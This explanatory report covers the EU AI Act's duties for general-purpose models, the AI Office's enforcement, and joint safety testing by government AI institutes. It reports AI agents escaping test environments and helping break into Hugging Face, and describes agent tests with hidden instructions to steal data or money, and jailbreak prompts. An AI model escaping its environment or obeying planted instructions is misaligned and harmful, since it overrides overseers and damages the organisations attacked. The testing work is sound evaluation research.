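# International cooperation on trustworthy AI and the EU's regulation of general-purpose models

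## What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, the products and services that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns the models on which these systems are built. The same large language model may be used in thousands of products, and the firms that build those products usually cannot inspect it. The Act therefore puts some duties on the provider, the company or body that develops the model and places it on the market.

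The AI Office supervises these providers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has more than 125 staff. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the office also promotes the EU's approach abroad and works with similar institutions in other countries. Its supervisory and international work overlap a good deal because most of the leading models come from companies outside the EU.

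### Which models fall under the rules

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products, regardless of how the company markets it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

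Generality is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large dataset. There are exceptions for models above the threshold that are too narrow and for models below it that are general enough. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quoted Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, who thought this was probably the most important part of the guidelines, since a model trained for one narrow task can stay outside the rules even if its training used a lot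 of computing power.

The rules for providers also don't apply to most firms that adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's interpretation, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only the change.

Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model it judges equivalent in capability or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission's *General Purpose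 AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that which models qualify may change as the state of the art advances, and that only a handful of companies developed such models at the time.

"Frontier model" is a looser term that the Act does not define. Researchers, companies and governments use it for the most capable models at a given moment, so it does not match the EU's category exactly. A model that crossed 10^25 operations some years ago may since have fallen well behind the frontier, but it stays in the EU's category until the Commission accepts an argument for removing it or raises the threshold.

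### Working out the number

Engineers estimate training compute as about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen while the training program works out how to correct the error.

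Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

The result is a fifth above the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. With half as much text, the result would be 6 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply.

The formula also reproduces one of the Commission's own examples, a "Model A" that PPC Land reported from the guidelines. With 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, it comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just short of the 10^23 rule of thumb and about 130 times below 10^25. Another example, "Model H", is calculated from hardware use. It has only one billion parameters but was trained for 370,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips. That took 6.5 × 10^23 operations, nearly nine times as many as the larger Model A, so parameter count alone does not determine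 training compute. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of the guidelines to counting training compute.

Compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is also a crude test, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations and better chips make any given number cheaper to reach. The Act's drafters knew this, and recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls the threshold an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability benchmarks. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but in the text in force from 27 July 2026 it is still 10^25.

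A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The provider may argue in the same notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying from the day the provider learns of the decision. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

All this depends heavily on what providers declare. In late 2026, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

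### What providers must do

Article 53 sets the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. As the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives them, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act
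- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption ends if the model is classed as having systemic risk.

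Article 55 then adds four duties for systemic-risk models. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use
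- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these large risks: the use of models for cyberattacks, the harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

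Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols" for testing models but doesn't name any, and it sets no score at which a model is too dangerous to sell. Designing a good test for, say, help with biological weapons is hard, and much of the experience in running such tests belongs to the companies that develop the models and to AI institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI) in other countries. This is the main reason an EU law about models on the EU market needs international cooperation to work well.

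The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns against reading this law as a general delay, since the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

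### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers and follow Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it sets out concrete practices for meeting the four duties of Article 55.

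Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds providers whether or not they sign. Signing changes how a provider proves that it complies. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Other providers must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives a presumption of conformity. Providers may rely on the Code only until such a standard exists.

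Meta had already said it would not sign when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories besides xAI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is still not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. In April 2026 the Commission had listed 28 signatories besides xAI. Eight have since been removed and one added, and the Commission published no reason with the new list. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, so the Code's coverage of the most capable models has hardly changed.

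Signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the text. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released something unsafe. According to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

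### Where "trustworthy AI" comes from

EU officials describe the aim of these rules as trustworthy AI. The phrase became established in policy in 2019. In April, a group of experts convened by the Commission published ethics guidelines that define AI as trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines break this down into seven requirements, including human oversight and accountability. In May, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles for trustworthy AI. The United States supported them, and in June the G20, which includes China, drew on them for its own statement.

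None of these texts is legally binding. The AI Act later used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in its statement of purpose, but Article 3 does not define it. The lack of a definition makes the phrase useful in diplomacy and lets governments endorse trustworthy AI together without having agreed on any test, threshold or deadline.

### Four ways for rules to fit together

Cooperation on rules can mean at least four things, which differ in how much each side has to give up.

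Identical rules are the simplest form of cooperation to describe. Norway and Sweden both drive on the right, so drivers who cross the border have nothing to relearn. For AI models, two jurisdictions would write the same threshold and duties into their laws. This alone would not save a company any work, because each authority could still require its own test.

Interoperability requires less. Regulators in Brussels and elsewhere could use the same evaluation report and reach their own conclusions, just as a mortgage lender and a visa office can each apply their own criteria to the same payslip.

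Equivalence is a unilateral decision. A university may decide that a foreign school diploma shows the same level as the domestic one, although the lessons were different. It does not need the foreign school's consent and can later reverse its decision. The Commission would be doing something similar if it decided that another country's safety law achieved the same result as the AI Act.

Mutual recognition binds both sides. A driver with a Portuguese licence can drive in Finland without sitting a new test, and a Finnish driver can do the same in Portugal. Each country relies on examiners it does not employ. Under mutual recognition of AI tests, the AI Office would accept a foreign institute's results as if they were its own, and the institute would accept the AI Office's. This arrangement saves the most duplicate work but is the hardest to agree on, because a bad test in one place becomes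 a problem in the other.

### One model, many authorities

The need for such an arrangement became clearer in 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

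In early November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Both companies had reported cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said several US states were investigating. According to Uuk, the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

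Under a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, the same companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also agreed to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at the meeting that set these dates. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's Code, while Meta and Nvidia have not. A company whose AI agent escapes may therefore have to answer different questions about it from the AI Office, investigators in several US states and its own auditor.

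## How the AI Act reaches foreign developers and authorities

The AI Act applies to a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou if it supplies its models in the EU. Article 2, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is based in the EU or in a "third country", the EU's term for any country outside it.

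### Placing a model on the EU market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, according to the definition on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* page. The supply can be free or paid, but it must be part of a commercial activity. Common ways listed in Recital 97 include offering the model as a software library, as a download or through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to a model on the provider's servers. A US company that opens its API to customers in Lyon has placed its model on the EU market, even if the model runs only on servers in Texas.

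A developer can stay outside these rules by keeping its model out of the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU but another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there, that firm counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The Act reaches further for AI systems than for models. Under a clause that mentions systems but not models, it also covers foreign providers and professional users of a system if people in the EU use its output, for example when a company abroad uses AI to screen job applications for a Belgian employer.

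Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places its model on the market. The representative is the AI Office's contact inside the EU. It checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

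### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model reaches the market. Other EU law still applies to this work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

In autumn 2026 this exemption became the main legal question in the Act's first big enforcement case. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other organisations over the summer did so during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers consider testing outside the Act's scope. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the exemption more narrowly. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and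 affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the text. The duties depend on a provider supplying a model to others, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The clause on real-world testing may not support the reading much either, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

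Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another argument from people familiar with the case, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has more support in the Act, since the Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks extends to a model's development. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen likewise defended the Act as covering a model's whole life cycle. The exemption ends with release, so it no longer protects a company that tests a model it already sells in the EU. But if the model is new, the company can answer that Article 55 does not yet apply to it.

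The AI Act may apply even to models that never reach customers. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš (2026) cites in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a research model for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. She argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Recital 97 leaves some room for her view. It exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might not qualify for this exemption. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

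### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026, providers could decline to help the AI Office with its inquiries. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had said they would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models from that month. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the office is the only authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models, so a foreign developer does not have to deal with 27 national regulators about its model.

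Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

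A request for documents can only produce what the provider has written down, and many of the judgements in those documents are the provider's own. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from the safety document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. She considers this choice defensible, but the document presents it as if it were a technical matter. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make such choices, so that it can compare the choices between companies.

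Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. It can do so when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission's decision to specify the technical means, conditions and time limit for access. It also allows access to extend to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logging that would record what its testers do.

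Independent experts may run the tests on the Commission's behalf. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing if it believes an expert does not meet the criteria.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may request measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If a model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can easily withdraw it by closing access for EU customers. Withdrawal has much less effect once the provider has published the weights,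 because copies are then on computers it does not control.

These steps can take months. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act before it opens proceedings, including by temporarily keeping a model off the market. To do so, there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make an initial finding that the provider has probably broken the law.

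Article 101 sets the fines. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, that is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) shows that the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and that any step in its investigation interrupts this period. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

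### The record so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had used the first of these powers several times, but it had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93 and no fine.

The first requests went out in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date falls on the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn, so it may be the date of the announcement. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the second set alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame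 des informations* (2026) gives that number for both sets together. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names or the countries where they were based.

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of the same round. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents that it found insufficient, according to Constantin's account of a Euronews report. By 9 October the Commission had formally demanded information from the two companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported, and that day Virkkunen convened the scientific panel to discuss the incidents. The office sent more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters that every company had by then answered the office's August requests, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

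OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's requests for information on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Several news outlets had been calling this an investigation since October. It is one in the ordinary sense, but the Commission had not announced proceedings that could lead to a fine.

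The Commission is also preparing to use Article 92. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it told journalists that it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

### Provisions that look outward

Four articles of the Act deal with cooperation beyond the EU's borders on codes, standards, policy or certificates.

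| Provision | What it provides | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 56 | The AI Office takes international approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice | It need not adopt any of them |
| Article 40 | Those who write European standards help to strengthen global cooperation and consider existing international standards | The international standards must be consistent with EU values, fundamental rights and interests |
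| Article 66 | The AI Board contributes to cooperation with foreign authorities and international organisations, and advises the Commission on international matters | The Board cannot conclude agreements |
| Article 39 | Foreign testing bodies may do the work of EU ones if their country has an agreement with the EU | It covers high-risk AI systems only |

Article 39 of the Act comes closest to mutual recognition. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale. If the EU concluded an agreement with Japan, for example, a Japanese body could issue that certificate, provided it met the requirements for notified bodies or ensured an equivalent level of compliance.

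Article 39 does not help a model developer because it is in Chapter III of the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, Chapter V covers the model and Chapter III covers the agent if it is high-risk. A program that identifies people in video footage might therefore get its certificate from a foreign body one day, but the general-purpose model inside it, which needs no certificate, could not.

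### When the Commission may share confidential information abroad

Article 78 of the AI Act governs whether the AI Office can send its test results for a model to a government body in another country. The office might want to do so if, for example, it found that a model also sold in that country could discover weaknesses in software that controls power grids.

The article binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act. On SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* page, the protected information includes intellectual property, trade secrets and source code. The Commission's European Commission's *Recital 167* page adds public and national security interests and classified information. The clause on foreign authorities, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, then sets several conditions. In practice, the AI Office would have to work through these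 questions:

1. Is the information confidential? If not, Article 78 does not stand in the way. The office can share a general description of its test method, for instance, if it gives away no company's secrets.
2. Is the exchange necessary? The foreign body's general interest in the subject would probably not be enough.
3. Does the exchange comply with the relevant international and trade agreements?
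4. Is the recipient a regulatory authority of a third country?
5. Is there a confidentiality arrangement with the recipient, either bilateral or multilateral?
6. Does that arrangement guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality?

If the answers are all yes, the Commission may share the information, but it doesn't have to. Member states can use the same clause.

The fourth question poses a problem for AI safety. On a strict reading, neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its nearest American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, qualifies, because the first tests models but is not a regulator and the second belongs to a non-regulatory agency. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, has an almost identical clause, but SpringLex's *Article 63 Confidentiality* page shows that it refers to "relevant authorities" instead. The Commission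 could argue that the difference in wording does not matter, or send the information through a foreign regulator. The AI Act's clause does not mention international organisations.

Article 78 also preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. The AI Office could probably use this to tell another government that a model is dangerous, but it is much less clear that it could include the test results. The simplest route may be for the provider to send its own information to the foreign body or let the AI Office do so. The provider's consent would address the trade secrets, but not any national security concern.

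Sharing in the other direction carries a different risk: a foreign institute that gives the Commission a report to support a case against a provider may have that report disclosed. If the Commission relies on the report in its preliminary findings, the implementing regulation entitles the provider to a copy with confidential passages removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full text under strict conditions. Anyone who supplied a document voluntarily is taken to have agreed to this. The regulation protects the correspondence and confidential information of "other competent authorities" but does not specify whether these include foreign ones. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its models might hesitate to send such a report.

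Oxford Law Blogs (2025) made a different criticism of Article 78, that it balances trade secrets against oversight badly, and argued that regulators should have access on confidential but enforceable terms. The 2026 implementing regulation partly provides this within the EU by granting broad access rights and binding experts to secrecy, but it does not create a similar arrangement for authorities abroad.

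### No procedure for recognising a foreign evaluation

The Act gives the Commission no procedure for recognising another country's evaluation of a general-purpose model, whether by an equivalence decision or by mutual recognition. EU data protection law addresses a comparable problem by letting the Commission decide that a country protects personal data adequately, after which companies may transfer data there without further authorisation. The AI Act also has no procedure for joint evaluations, and no duty to inform foreign authorities when the AI Office restricts a model that is also on sale in their countries.

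A foreign test can still be useful evidence. If the UK institute has tested a model before release, the provider can include the report in its documentation, and the AI Office may choose not to repeat the work. A worrying result from abroad could also prompt the office to open its own evaluation. But the Commission could not request measures against a systemic risk based on the foreign result alone, because Article 93 ties such measures to an evaluation under Article 92.

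The Commission can also appoint foreign specialists as experts. The scientific panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity, already includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a further call. The rules on selecting experts contain no nationality test, so a foreign institute might qualify too. It would have to show that its agreements with AI companies do not compromise its independence. It would also work for the Commission under EU secrecy rules, so it could not freely pass what it learned to its own government.

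## Joint testing by government AI institutes

To rely on another government's test of a model, the AI Office would need reason to believe that its own test would have given the same result. Since 2024, a group of governments has been checking whether their results match by running the same tests on the same models. The scores often differed, and the governments learned most from working out why.

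### The Network and its members

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of that statement and first met in San Francisco that November. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The AI Office represents the EU. France also has its own seat, but Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul statement too, do not.

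In San Francisco the members issued a joint statement agreeing that risk assessments of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The statement prescribes no particular test, so two institutes could follow it and still disagree about the same model.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a move away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. NIST's *International Network for Advanced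 AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the US aims for taking part, which include promoting innovation and countering authoritarian influence. In practice the work changed less than the new name suggests, because the joint exercises had been about methods from the start.

The Network has no authority over its members or over AI companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members fund the Network jointly. The money could pay for a secretariat and help members with fewer resources.

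The Network's members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), does not mention a fourth.

| Exercise | Models | Material | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | US, UK and Singapore |
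| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | Mistral Large | Cybench and a French benchmark | UK |
| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | Cybench and Intercode | UK, AI Office and Australia |

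All these models are now well behind the frontier, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. The reasons the scores changed still apply to newer models.

### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the three institutes used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They knew that at least two of these were probably too easy to tell good models apart. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that they wanted to learn how to run a test together, and that any benchmark would do for that.

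The simplest one, GSM8K, consists of maths problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. The US measured 96.4% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. Chance could not explain the gap between the US and Singapore. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of the US score, a measure of how much it would vary with a different sample of questions, is:

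√(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) ≈ 0.005, or half a percentage point

To explain the 6.5-point gap, the institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced it to the limit on the length of the model's output and to parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. A correct solution counts as an error if the limit cuts the model off before it states its answer, or if the program looks for the number in the wrong place. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, although the model itself had not changed.

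The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. Its F1 score combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall R (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here the institutes deliberately chose different prompts. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore's added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US institute had the model reason before answering and spent time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed only in the US, though none of the institutes had made a mistake. The UK score shows roughly what a user gets from a plain question, while the US score is closer to what the model can do with expert help.

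Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were always in English, which may have caused part of the difference.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In February 2025 the members turned to safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Their prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine languages, and Singapore then collected the models' answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

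A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language at the institutes then graded the answers, and their judgement decided the published score. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored a little below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

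The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on at most 5% of the English answers, but on 10.6% of those in Mandarin, 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. For Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the safety gap that the institutes were trying to measure.

Warnings were the most common reason the grader wrongly accepted an answer. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and advised the user to consult a professional. The grader accepted the answer because of this warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it still helped the user go ahead with the test.

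Translation caused subtler problems. Canada reviewed the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to violate copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright in Canada ended in 2016, so the request was harmless there and the literal translation no longer tested for copyright violation. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

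The jailbreaking scores also call for some caution because the testers combined the system instructions, which a developer normally gives separately, with the user's prompt in a single message. This made it less clear which instructions the model should obey, so the scores do not show how well it would resist the same attack in an ordinary product.

The UK ran all the cybersecurity tests in its own open-source software, Inspect, with settings the members had agreed beforehand. Each of Cybench's 40 tasks ran ten times in English and ten times in Korean, which gave 800 attempts, and the French benchmark added 130,000. In the pilot, the institutes had used both Inspect and Singapore's program Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the common format sped up the review and saved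 time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their logs.

### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents. For the part on leaks and fraud, Singapore gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, such as a program for sending email. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third kind was vague or risky, such as sending a document to one of two people with the same name.

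*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate across languages of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. These rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent that failed a vague task because it could not operate a tool got the same "fail" as one that leaked a password. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong for such practical reasons. Conversely, some agents copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text and passed, though they may never have recognised it as an attack.

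Translation created more failures of this kind. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool might stop working. Each institute therefore had to decide which parts of the code to translate, following the habits of programmers in its country.

The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04

The true rate could easily be eight points higher or lower, even before accounting for disagreements between reviewers, so a small gap between two languages means little. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns in the agents' behaviour than to exact figures.

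Two other models acted as graders. On average they disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. How much this changes a score depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose human reviewers pass 46 of 100 tasks and the grader disagrees with them on 23. If it wrongly passes 18 and wrongly fails 5, the pass rate becomes:

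46 + 18 − 5 = 59%

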